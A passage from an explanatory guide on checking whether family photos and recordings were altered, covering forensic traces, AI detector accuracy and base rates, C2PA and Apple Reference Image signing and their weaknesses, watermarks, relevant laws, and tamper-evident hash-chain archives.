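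For the dinner photo, that means looking for a repeated wallpaper pattern, a shadow without a person or a stray hand on someone's shoulder. But a good edit may leave nothing odd. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) compared plausible and implausible edits using nine tools that try to mark the altered area. When the implausible edit looked visibly wrong, all nine located it better than its plausible counterpart. An edit that leaves an empty chair at a family dinner is plausible, so these tools may have more trouble locating it.

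### What phone processing and AI editors do to these traces

Several of these methods assume that a camera records a scene once and that any later change is local. A phone that merges a burst of frames shifts and blends them, so a pixel in the finished photo may not correspond to a single pixel on the sensor. Noise reduction weakens the fingerprint further, and AI zoom adds detail that never came from the sensor. An examiner may therefore find strange textures or missing noise in a photo that nobody has edited.

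The position paper *Deepfakes* (2025) describes a small test that used an iPhone 13 mini to photograph the same scenes in good and poor light. Poor light triggered the phone's automatic merging and enhancement, and one detector's accuracy fell by 50 percent.

Von Stryk and Keuper looked for this effect on a larger scale. For most of the twelve detectors they tested, phones with heavier processing did not produce more false alarms. But only 212 of the photos in their collection came from phones released in 2021 or later, so nobody yet knows how the newest phones compare.

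AI editors cause a different problem. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that editors controlled by typed instructions regenerate the whole image, even for one small change. Seams and differences in compression largely disappear, because the same process produced every part of the picture.

In one experiment, researchers restored the original content in the edited area of AI-edited photos, which undid the edit but left the editor's output everywhere else. They also pasted only the edited area into the original photo. Detectors trained on that editor's pictures detected the undone edits more easily than the real ones, because they were mainly recognising that a photo had been through the editor. If such a detector flags the dinner photo, somebody may have used the editor to remove Ana or to brighten the room.

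### Mains hum and splices in recordings

Recordings can pick up a faint hum from the electricity supply, at about 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, and the drift is the same across the whole grid. If somebody has logged the grid frequency, an examiner can match the drift in a recording to the log and estimate when the recording was made.

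The hum can also reveal a cut. At 50 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. If somebody cuts out a piece whose length isn't a whole number of cycles, the wave jumps at the join. An examiner could look for this jump where Ana says she "will pay" you back, in case somebody removed the word "not".

*Towards Unconstrained Audio Splicing Detection and Localization with Neural Networks* (2022) describes other traces of splicing. Compressed audio consists of short frames, and a cut can misalign them. Background noise may suddenly become louder or softer, the sound may match a different microphone, or the echo may change because the inserted words were recorded in another room.

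Some recordings contain no usable hum, and software that cleans up speech can remove both the hum and the background noise. The software can also make the noise level change abruptly where nothing was cut. As with photos, the examiner needs the original file and should know what the recording app does to the sound.

### How well AI detectors work outside the laboratory

AI detectors are meant to replace all this work with a single score. Researchers often rate them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector gets 100.

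Many detectors score close to 100 percent on the data their developers used. On the real-world material that Chandra and colleagues collected, the AUC of freely available detectors fell by 45 percent for images, 48 percent for audio and 50 percent for video. The best commercial systems correctly classified 82 percent of the images, 89 percent of the audio and 78 percent of the videos. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, later reached 81 percent on the images by improving the tuning of a simple free detector.

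Newer image tests are harder. The test by Yu and colleagues used 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

| Type of system | Fakes detected | Genuine photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% |
| Language models specialised in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% |
| General AI models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% |
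| Best general model, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% |

The general models did better partly because they used clues that a family photo doesn't have, such as a recognisable news event, a caption or a watermark. For pictures embedded in posts, cropping away everything around the image lowered the models' detection rate by 13 percentage points on average.

The test also included 20 edited pictures with their originals, the closest parallel to the photo without Ana. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems classified both versions as real.

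Detectors trained on one AI editor's output can do much better, but only on that editor's work, and you rarely know which editor a relative used. Nguyen and colleagues found that no existing detector had an AUC above 58 on edits by Google's Nano Banana. They then trained three forensic detectors on such edits. These reached AUCs of 93 to 100 on a set of photos edited with Nano Banana, but only 41 to 70 when a different AI editor had changed the same photos.

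Results also depend on where the developer sets the threshold for calling something fake. Von Stryk and Keuper tried two thresholds for a detector called UnivFD. The detector wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of genuine phone photos with a threshold based on older fakes, and 39 percent of the same photos with one based on modern fakes.

Video detectors have similar trouble. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on clips of people speaking, including some from seven recent AI generators. All nine were trained on an older set of face-swap videos, and their AUCs ranged from 44 to 70, where 50 is chance. People correctly identified 53 percent of the fake clips and 76 percent of the real ones.

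Results are better for voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a detector classified 94.5 percent of the clips correctly, but it scored below 85 percent on two families of voice generator. Human listeners recognised 71 percent of the fakes. They accepted only 64 percent of the genuine recordings, down from 73 percent in 2021, so people have become more suspicious of real voices without getting better at spotting fake ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about the leading product, reports that 13 systems now score above 95 percent on a commercial testing company's public leaderboard.

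A restaurant recording is harder to check than a clean clip. Chandra and colleagues found that even detectors they had trained on their own material were 18 percent less accurate when there was music in the background. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) tested detectors on fake speech sent into a call digitally or played aloud through a speaker. After training on realistic material, the best overall system caught 88 percent of the digital fakes and 76 percent of those played aloud, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

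Some systems also explain their verdicts, which can make them seem more trustworthy than they are. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to write down its evidence before deciding, and it sometimes reported signs of editing in genuine photos. When they gave it the reasoning from a different picture, its verdict followed that reasoning every time. If an assistant tells you that the shadow beside your grandmother looks wrong, it is worth checking the shadow yourself.

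### Why most flagged photos are genuine

Suppose you run a detector on a library of 20,000 photos, 20 of which have been altered. It catches 90 percent of altered photos and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones, which is better than most systems performed in the tests above.

- **Altered photos flagged:** 90 percent of 20 = 18
- **Genuine photos flagged:** 5 percent of 19,980 = 999
- **Share of flags that are right:** 18 / (18 + 999) = 1.8 percent

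You would have to look through 1,017 flagged photos to find 18 altered ones, and the detector would still miss two. At the rates of the best model in Yu and colleagues' test, the detector would flag about 12 altered photos and 314 genuine ones, so just under 4 percent of the flagged photos would be altered.

A detector's flags are more often wrong where fakes are rare. The best commercial image detector in Chandra and colleagues' test was right 99 percent of the times it flagged a picture, but fakes were common in that collection and are probably rare in a family library. Because accuracy alone hides this problem, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that developers report how often a flag is right for a stated proportion of fakes.

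The same detector is much more useful on a photo you already have reason to doubt. If your note, your brother's account and an odd gap at the table make you think there is an even chance somebody edited the dinner photo, a flag from the 90-percent detector would raise the probability to about 95 percent. This assumes the detector works as well on your photo as on its test photos, which is doubtful if the edit removed only a small part of the image.

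### When an examination finds nothing

You learn much less if the detector doesn't flag the photo. If you again start from an even chance that somebody edited it, a clean result lowers the probability only from 50 to 45 percent with the average rates of the visual detectors in Yu and colleagues' test. With the best general model, it falls to 29 percent. Both figures are probably too low for the photo without Ana, because many of the fakes in the test were complete inventions and most systems missed the small edits.

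Other methods can also miss an edit. Whoever edited the file may have copied over the original metadata, and an AI editor may have smoothed over any seam. If somebody cropped Ana out, all the remaining pixels are genuine.

Finding no signs of editing is stronger evidence that a file is unchanged when the method would very probably have found a change. If the file's hash matches that of a copy that has been out of reach since the dinner, the file hasn't been edited since then. A detector that misses most small removals could easily find nothing in a file that has had one. Before relying on an examiner's report of no signs of editing, it helps to ask which kinds of edit their tests would have caught, and how often.

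## How cameras sign photographs, and how signing fails

An examiner can only find an edit that left traces. If the camera adds a digital signature when it takes a photo, anyone can detect a later change to the file, however skilful the edit. Checking the signature gives a yes or no instead of a probability. But a valid signature shows only that a particular key signed the file. To know whether the photo shows who was at the dinner, you also need to know what was in front of the lens and who could use the key.

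### How C2PA signs a photo

Most cameras that sign photos use the C2PA standard. Leica and Nikon started adding support for it in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) of Google explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. Signing a photo takes five steps:

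1. The camera writes statements about the photo, called assertions. One might give the time, and another might say that a camera created the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the image data and stores this as another assertion.
3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a short record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and adds a certificate, a document in which a recognised authority links the matching public key to a company or product.
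5. It packs the assertions, claim, signature and certificate into a manifest and stores this in the photo file.

In short:

claim = hash(assertion 1), hash(assertion 2), and so on

signature = sign(claim, secret key)

Suppose a relative removes Ana from a signed photo and leaves the manifest alone. The image no longer matches the hash from step 2. The relative could replace that hash, but then the assertion containing it would no longer match the claim. If they updated the claim to match, the signature would no longer be valid. They could sign the new claim with their own key, but they wouldn't have a certificate from an authority that verification programs trust.

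That leaves two ways to pass off the edited photo. The relative can delete the credentials, so there is nothing to check, or get a trusted device to sign the false picture. Most signing failures involve one of these.

### What happens after an edit

People have good reasons to edit signed photos, but any edit to the image breaks the match with the original hash. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore adds a new manifest with a new hash and keeps the old manifest as part of the photo's history. If your brother crops the dinner photo and later brightens it, the file contains three manifests, one from the camera and two from the editing program.

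C2PA's guidance for developers also describes an "update manifest", which is used to change the information about a photo without changing the picture. Someone might use one to remove an assertion giving the location. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, the new claim can list what was removed from an earlier manifest. You could then see that the location had been removed, but not what it was.

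The history doesn't contain the earlier picture at full size. Without the original file, you can't recompute the camera's hash, so you have to trust that the editing program checked the original and recorded its changes correctly. If it recorded a crop as a brightness change, the signature would still be valid.

In a security paper about its own rival system, Apple (2026) argues that a failure anywhere in C2PA's chain of edits can compromise the file's history, and that a viewer has no way to detect it. This is a weakness if you have only the final file, but if you also have the original, you can compare the two yourself.

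### What photo apps show

If a photo has Content Credentials, Google Photos displays them in the photo's information panel, under the heading "How this was made". They show whether the picture came from a camera and whether someone edited it with AI or other tools.

Google Messages now does the same for photos, videos and audio that other people send. On Android, you press and hold the item, tap Info and look for "How this was made", as Sood (2026) explains in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*. The app doesn't judge whether the item is real or fake.

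An entry about AI editing could refer to removing Ana or to removing a bottle from the table. What the tool changed matters more than what kind of tool it was, but the entry does give you a reason to ask for the original.

An entry saying that a photo came from a camera doesn't guarantee that the photo is accurate, because phones that use C2PA sign the picture after their own software has processed it. If AI zoom has changed a licence plate, as in the examples from Masud and colleagues, the phone will sign the picture with the wrong letters, and the signature will only help detect later changes. The credentials might disclose that the phone used AI, but not which letters it got wrong.

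Credentials are also still uncommon. In 2025 PetaPixel spent two weeks testing a browser extension that displays them and found it "mostly useless". It blamed the standard's disjointed rollout rather than the extension.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple introduced a different system, Apple Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. It gives the owner a second, protected version of a photo to compare with the one they edit, but it doesn't record a history of edits.

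Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS describes how the feature works in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Each camera sensor generates its own secret key on the factory line and never releases it. When the owner selects Reference mode, the camera restarts in a state where its software can't alter the pixels. The sensor then signs the raw data before the phone's operating system receives it. A separate security chip signs the few values that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting.

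Apple calls the result a digital negative because, like a film negative, it needs developing before anyone can view it properly. If the owner chooses to develop it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed so that not even Apple can see the data on them. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same phone. They turn the raw data into a colour picture, adjust its tones and compress it, and Apple signs the finished reference image.

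*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes passages of Apple's paper which say that outside experts can examine the software that does this. The Photos app lets the owner view the reference image alongside the main photo. If your brother had taken the dinner photo this way and later erased Ana from the main copy, she would still be in the reference image. You wouldn't need to know which tool he had used or whether it had recorded the edit.

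The system also narrows down when the phone took the photo. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After taking the photo, it requests another timestamp. If the first is from 8:50 p.m. and the second is from 9:04 p.m., the phone took the photo between those times.

This also works without a connection, but less precisely. If the restaurant is in a basement with no signal, the first timestamp might be from 7 p.m. and the second from 11 p.m. You couldn't tell whether the photo was from before or after the conversation about the loan, but you could still tell it was from that evening. Apple contrasts this with earlier systems that relied on the operating system's time, which could be wrong.

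### What a reference image leaves out

The owner has to select Reference mode before taking a photo, and few people will do that at a family meal where a cousin happens to offer to repay a loan. They are more likely to use it when they already expect a dispute, such as over damage to a car or the condition of a rented flat. It works only with the main camera on the two Pro models, so it can't protect pictures taken with the telephoto or front camera.

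Access to Apple Reference Image also depends on where you live. Apple didn't offer the feature in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not take them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). The feature was still unavailable in the EU in mid-October, according to Fabry's *Apple Reference Image* (2026), published on a Dutch site about Apple products.

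Apple puts the same Apple signature on every reference image, so the image doesn't show whose phone took it. Apple says it does this because other systems make photographers or institutions vouch for images with their own credentials, which could endanger people working in conflict zones. That description doesn't fit every rival, since Lynch and Hanna describe the certificates on Pixel phones as private by design too.

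For the same reason, two reference images can't serve as public proof that they came from one phone. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that they could but, as a reader pointed out, Apple's paper says that an outside observer cannot tell whether two images came from the same device.

Gregory approves of the system not needing location data, which can be inaccurate and can compromise privacy. But in a family dispute, you may want to know where a picture was taken. A reference image from your brother would show that an iPhone took the picture between two times. You would still need other evidence that it was his phone and that the table was the one you sat at.

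Another of Schneier's readers quotes a warning from Apple that a digital negative may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if you zoomed in. If you zoomed in on your grandmother, the negative might also show Ana beside her. After developing a negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless you recover it. If an argument seems likely, it could be worth recovering the negative and keeping it private.

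### Who can withdraw a signature

Any system that relies on secret keys needs a way to handle misused ones. Under C2PA, the remedy is to revoke the key's certificate, so that programs that check signatures stop trusting those made with the key.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in the summer of 2025, and a photographer soon showed that a fault let the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. That was reasonable, because nobody could be sure which signed pictures were genuine, but owners who had used the camera honestly also lost the proof attached to their photos.

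Revocation works only if the program verifying the photo checks for it and responds properly. Some programs that meet the standard have accepted signatures made with certificates already known to be compromised, and different programs have given different results for the same file. It makes sense to check an important photo with more than one program and to find out when each last updated its list.

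Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. To do so, it keeps a private record that links photos to sensors but contains no image data. Gregory explains that Apple also runs an AI model that scores how well the raw data match the physical characteristics expected of its sensors. If a series of photos from one camera drifts far enough from those characteristics, Apple can revoke every photo that sensor has taken.

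The score is a probability, so the system is less clear-cut than the signature alone. Apple keeps the workings of the model secret. Gregory considers that defensible because publishing them would help forgers, but the secrecy would also make it hard for an owner who lost a genuine photo this way to challenge the result.

One of Schneier's readers worries that someone could abuse revocation to discredit a journalist's evidence by declaring the device compromised. Nothing suggests that Apple has done this, but a signed photograph's credibility still depends on whoever controls revocation. If a later owner of a second-hand phone used its camera to forge images and Apple revoked the whole sensor, the first owner's genuine pictures would lose their verified status too.

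### Photographing a screen

You can get a false picture signed without breaking any cryptography by displaying it on a good screen and taking a photo of it. The camera then signs an accurate record of what its sensor captured.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's system in September 2026 and also objected to its dependence on Apple's cloud. Gregory notes that specialist camera apps have checked for photographed screens for some time, but that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis does.

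Time limits make the trick harder if you know when the event took place. Suppose the dinner ended at 10 p.m., and at 11:30 a relative at home photographed an edited picture of it on a screen. The time on the new photo would be later than the dinner, but a signature without a reliable time wouldn't reveal this. Even accurate time limits wouldn't help if nobody remembered when the dinner was, or if somebody made the fake during the meal.

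Some Sony cameras record depth information along with the image, and a verification service Sony developed for news organisations uses it to judge whether the subject was a real scene or a flat picture. The result still needs interpretation, because a genuine photo of a painting or a printed letter also has a flat subject.

A three-dimensional scene can also be staged, and a reference image can't reveal that, as iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) points out. The first four Cottingley photographs would pass every signature check, and perhaps a depth check too, since the paper fairies were photographed with a real girl in a real landscape.

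### A forged signature from an Android phone

On August 25, 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with valid credentials identifying it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) also linked to a video that YouTube labeled "Captured with a camera", although no camera had recorded it.

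The Pixel Camera app, Buchanan's target, had the highest security rating in the C2PA programme. Lynch and Hanna say a mobile app could get that rating only on Android. Buchanan didn't need to extract the secret signing keys, which sit in protected hardware. Somebody who takes full control of the phone can use that hardware to sign any picture, and the phone can't reliably detect this takeover.

Security updates can fix some of the weaknesses that give people this control. For example, an update stopped Buchanan's original attack on one Samsung phone. But other weaknesses are in the hardware of existing phones, and Buchanan argues that manufacturers can't realistically repair those, which would leave C2PA broken on Android as a whole.

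Buchanan says the companies involved had at least 90 days' notice. The only Google response Buchanan describes came on the day of publication, when the "Captured with a camera" label disappeared from the video. Buchanan assumed that someone at Google had removed it by hand. Removing one label doesn't fix the weakness that made it possible, and Buchanan linked to a different forgery.

The demonstration doesn't show how many signed photos are false. Taking control of a phone still requires some skill and a motive, so valid credentials remain some evidence that an ordinary family photo is authentic. They are weaker evidence when a lot of money is at stake, or when you suspect the person who gave you the photo. Buchanan also notes that governments and forensic companies collect undisclosed ways to break into phones, so the people best able to forge a signature may also have the most to gain from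 it.

A picture on an Android phone passes through the operating system before the phone signs it, so someone who controls the system can substitute another picture. Apple's design addresses this attack more directly because the sensor signs the picture before the operating system receives it. Before the launch, Buchanan suspected that Apple's control over both hardware and software would give it a significant advantage, and that the easiest attacks might then be photographing screens.

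Gregory also thinks Apple's method is the most reliable yet for showing that a photo records reality. WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building their own tools for trustworthy photos about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria. Gregory has long wanted cameras to have such a feature, has worked on C2PA, and was briefed by Apple before the launch. Outsiders have had less than three months to look for flaws in phones that people can buy.

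Some critics would have preferred Apple to use C2PA, the open standard. One of Schneier's readers argued that it could do the same job and would work with other companies' products. Apple does let other developers build apps for viewing reference images on its own systems. But C2PA records what happened to a file, as long as every program reports accurately, while a reference image shows what the file looked like at the start. Someone who has only the edited copy has no reference image to compare it with.

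### When the credentials are missing

Many websites and messaging apps strip data from photos when people upload them, often to make files smaller or to protect privacy. That can remove Content Credentials along with the location and camera settings. Anyone who wants to hide an edit can also delete the credentials or take a screenshot of the photo.

A missing credential is weak evidence that a photo was altered or faked, because the photo may come from an older phone or a messaging app may have removed the data. Treating unsigned photos as suspicious would cast doubt on nearly every family album. But if you know your brother's phone signs every photo, and the "original file" he sends has no credentials, you can reasonably ask for the file directly from his phone.

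*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), compares signed provenance with two methods that don't depend on data stored beside the image. One is a fingerprint, a value computed from the picture's appearance. Unlike an ordinary hash, it changes little when someone shrinks or compresses the photo. A service can use it to find a stored record for a file that has lost its credentials. But this works only if someone has already stored the record, and a similar-looking photo could produce a false match.

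The other method is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but software can detect. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to pictures that its AI tools produce. Because the pattern is part of the image, it can survive when a website removes the metadata. In its September announcement of the iPhone 18 Pro (2026), Apple said that a software update later in the year would add SynthID to most photos edited with AI, depending on the edit.

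Like a detector's flag, such a watermark in the dinner photo would be evidence that AI was involved, but not of what it changed. If you find no watermark, somebody may still have cropped the photo, or edited it with another company's tool or one from before watermarks were common. Heavy editing can also weaken a watermark until software no longer detects it.

Google made its SynthID Detector generally available worldwide in October 2026, according to the Japanese site ケータイ Watch (2026). Later that month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The episode suggests that a flag is a reason to look for the original image, even when the flag comes from the company that designed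 the watermark.

### What signed data can reveal about you

Credentials can identify the person who made a file. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, Techdirt, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary maker installs editing software that supports C2PA. The setup asks for her name, email address and country, and she enters them without much thought. Later she wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the data in her files could expose her even though she has never used AI.

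WITNESS generally supports rules on AI transparency and helped draw up the EU's code of practice, so it isn't arguing against provenance itself. In personal records, a name in the credentials might help you establish in ten years which relative edited a photo, but everyone you send the file to would also receive that name. It is therefore worth keeping a complete private copy and checking what the shared one contains.

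### What the law requires

The EU and California both require some marking of AI-generated material, but only California has passed a rule for cameras. The main duties start as follows:

| Date | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Companies providing generative AI in the EU | Mark AI-generated or AI-altered output in a form that software can detect |
| August 2, 2026 | Companies whose AI generators are available in California and have over a million monthly users | Put hidden provenance data in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool |
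| January 1, 2027 | Large online platforms in California | Show users any provenance data they find, and not knowingly strip it |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in California | Embed provenance data in recordings by default and give users a choice about including it |

The European rule is in Article 50 of the AI Act. An amendment gave AI systems already on the market a few more months to comply. Masnick reports that the rules led Anthropic to watermark text generated by its AI. Masnick objects that such a mark treats very different uses alike, such as help with writing in a second language and deliberate deception.

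The EU's marking duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied, so people don't get a warning on every brightened photo. But whether a change is substantial depends on why you are looking at the picture. Removing a person from the edge of a holiday photo may seem trivial, but it matters if someone later uses the photo to check who was there.

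California's rule for platforms may help family photos more than its rule for AI companies, because many credentials disappear during an upload. Its rule for cameras also covers voice recorders, which could eventually help with recordings like the one of Ana's promise. The camera rule applies only to devices that manufacturers first produce for sale in 2028 or later, so it doesn't affect today's phones or the files on them.

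### Photos taken before signing

None of these systems can show how an old, unsigned photo was taken. If the dinner was two years ago, neither Google's Pixel 10 nor Apple's Reference mode existed yet, so a photo from either company's phones would have had no camera signature. You can't tell from the missing signature whether someone edited the picture.

You can add credentials to an old photo now, but they start from the file you have. If a relative edited Ana out of it last year and you sign the result today, the signature will protect the edited version. A program that supports C2PA may also add credentials when you next edit the photo, and the recorded history will begin with that edit.

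Photographing an old print with a new phone has the same limitation. The signature may be valid and the time accurate, but both apply to the moment you photographed the print. Similarly, a trusted timestamp added to the file today can show that the picture existed in this form by today, but not what it looked like on the night of the dinner.

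## Keeping a personal archive in which changes can be detected

You can protect your records from now on, though it's too late to protect the dinner photo as it was two years ago. A tamper-evident log lets you detect later changes and deletions, although it can't prevent them. It works for any file, including photos, recordings, transcripts and notes exported from an AI assistant.

### Chaining the entries

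The simplest such archive is a folder of files and a list of their hashes. If a relative edits someone out of a photo, the photo's hash will no longer match the one on the list. But if the list is on the same computer, anyone who can change the photo can probably change the list too.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took the paper laboratory notebook as their model. Its numbered pages are sewn in and scientists leave none blank, so it is hard to add or remove one later without leaving signs. A hash chain gives a digital list a similar property, because each entry depends on the one before:

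entry hash = hash(previous entry hash, hash of the item, date)

Suppose you had added three items after the dinner:

- E1 = hash(hash of the photo, March 6)
- E2 = hash(E1, hash of the recording, March 6)
- E3 = hash(E2, hash of your note, March 7)

If someone changes the photo, E1 changes, and so do E2 and E3. They could recalculate all three in an instant, so the chain alone doesn't stop them. But if you sent E3 to your brother on March 7, the new E3 won't match his copy, and he doesn't need to have seen the photo, the recording or the note to compare them.

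### Proving that one photo belongs to the archive

To check one photo against a chain, your brother would need every entry between that photo and the hash he kept. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far fewer. It combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. Public logs of website security certificates use these formulas, which the software documentation on pkg.go.dev sets out:

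leaf = hash(0, item)

node = hash(1, left hash, right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent someone from passing off a pair of hashes as an item. With four photos, the tree looks like this:

- L1, L2, L3 and L4 are the leaves.
- N12 = hash(1, L1, L2)
- N34 = hash(1, L3, L4)
- root = hash(1, N12, N34)

To prove that photo 3 belongs to the archive, you give your brother the photo, L4 and N12. He calculates L3 from the photo, then N34, then the root, and compares it with the root he already has. If you had changed a single pixel, he would get a different root, because a change in the data carries all the way up, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

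Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof:

hashes in the proof = log₂(number of items)

An archive of 65,536 photos has 16 levels, because 65,536 = 2¹⁶. The proof therefore takes 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each, plus a note of whether each hash goes on the left or the right. Doubling the number of photos adds only one hash to the proof.

The saving is much greater for large logs. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a log of 80 million computer events as an example. Proving that one event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. A household can manage without a tree, since a complete list of 65,536 hashes is only about two megabytes. For a household, the tree is more useful for privacy than for saving space, because you can prove that one photo is in the archive without handing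 over the whole list.

### Lodging the root with an outside service

Your brother may lose the root, or Ana may suspect that he is on your side. A timestamp service provides a witness with no stake in the loan.

Haber and Stornetta began with a service that keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. Such a service could read your files, lose them or lie about the date. If you send only a hash, the service can't read your files. If it signs the hash and the time, it doesn't need to store anything, but it could still sign a false date.

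Their main solution was to link everyone's timestamps. Each certificate includes details of the previous customer's request, so your hash also appears in the next customer's certificate. If you later bribed the service to backdate a false note to last March, it would have to change certificates that strangers already held. It could only avoid detection by inventing a chain of customers so long that anyone checking it would give up.

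They also proposed a method without a central service, in which the file's hash determines which users act as witnesses. If a tenth of users would lie and each hash selects 20 witnesses, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ hashes on average to find one that selects only liars.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) added Merkle trees, so that a service could combine many requests and publish a single root in a newspaper. Libraries keep newspapers for decades, and nobody can alter all the copies. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020).

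You can now choose between two main kinds of service. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes one kind, in which a company or other authority vouches that a hash existed before a given time. OpenTimestamps instead combines many people's hashes in a Merkle tree and records the root in Bitcoin's public ledger, so you depend on the ledger but don't have to trust a particular company.

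OpenTimestamps is free and needs no registration. *A timestamping proof standard*, published by OpenTimestamps, says that its website calculates the hash in your browser, so the file stays on your computer. Peter Todd, who developed OpenTimestamps, says that Bitcoin's recorded times are very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough to tell a note written the day after the dinner from one written during the argument two years later.

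A new OpenTimestamps proof is incomplete for the first few hours, and until you download the rest, checking it depends on a public server. Todd counted only four of these servers in a later post, and they keep running only if people maintain them, so it is worth saving the completed proof with your files.

The Starling Lab, a research group that works on trustworthy digital records, generally recommends a reputable timestamp authority unless you need to avoid trusting anyone. Its *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) suggests that archivists consider using both methods, and points out that a timestamp can rule out AI tools that didn't exist yet. If somebody claims that a generator from 2029 made your photo, a timestamp from 2026 proves them wrong, though it can't rule out generators that were available in 2026.

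A timestamp shows only the latest date a file could have been created. To show that you wrote a note after a certain moment, you can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's headlines. If you also timestamp the note that evening, you can show that you wrote it between the headlines' publication and the timestamp. This doesn't work for an old photo, because adding today's headlines dates only the combined file, not the photo.

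Hash functions can also weaken with age. If someone finds a way to make two files with the same hash, they could swap one for the other under an old timestamp. You can prevent this by timestamping the file and its old certificate together, using a newer method, before the old method fails. Haber and Stornetta originally suggested renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this, because the certificate contains only the old hash, which would be the same for both files.

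### Somebody has to check

Tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Crosby and Wallach also assume that the person keeping the log may be dishonest. Even with a family archive, Ana would assume the same about you if you used it to prove that she owed you money.

Someone who controls a log can show different people different versions, each internally consistent. They can also return to an old version and continue as if the later entries had never existed. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree that can prove that an item is in the log and that a newer version contains everything in an older one unchanged. Such proofs would also suit a log of an AI agent's actions. The proofs work only if the people checking them compare roots, or at least see the same one. A root is 64 characters long when written out, so you could share it in a family group chat.

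### Research on protecting memory aids

*Security and Privacy Implications of Pervasive Memory Augmentation* (Davies, Friday and colleagues, 2015) examines what these methods would require in a hypothetical system that helps people remember by collecting records from many devices and displaying some of them on nearby screens. Some of these devices would belong to other people. A meeting-room microphone, for example, may record better than the phone in your pocket, but you don't control it, and by the time you listen to the recording you may not remember enough to notice that something is wrong.

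Davies and colleagues also worry that an attacker could choose which genuine records you see, so that you remember some parts of an event better and others worse. A hash archive couldn't detect this, because every file would be intact. The researchers suggest software that would look for unusual patterns in what a system shows you, much as a virus checker looks for signs of an attack, but they didn't build it. It isn't clear how strong the effect is outside the laboratory, since the study of daily timelapses found no sign of it.

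Bexheti, Langheinrich and colleagues, in *Securely Storing and Sharing Memory Cues in Memory Augmentation Systems*, built a prototype camera in 2019 to meet two requirements:

- **User-controlled storage:** people should control where their records are, even if they pay a company to store them.
- **Integrity and provenance:** every record, including one received from someone else, should have reliable information about its origin and any changes.

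The camera signs information about each picture, including its hash, to reveal alterations and additions. To reveal deletions, it also numbers the pictures and marks both ends of the series with empty files called HEAD and TAIL. It then calculates a code for each picture:

code = MAC(secret key, hash of the picture, camera's serial number, picture's number)

A message authentication code (MAC) resembles a digital signature, except that the same secret key both makes and checks it. If an intruder deletes picture 57, the numbers jump from 56 to 58, and the intruder can't renumber the later pictures without the key. If you delete the picture yourself, you can replace it with an empty file called DELETED that has a valid code, so you can tell your own deletions from an intruder's.

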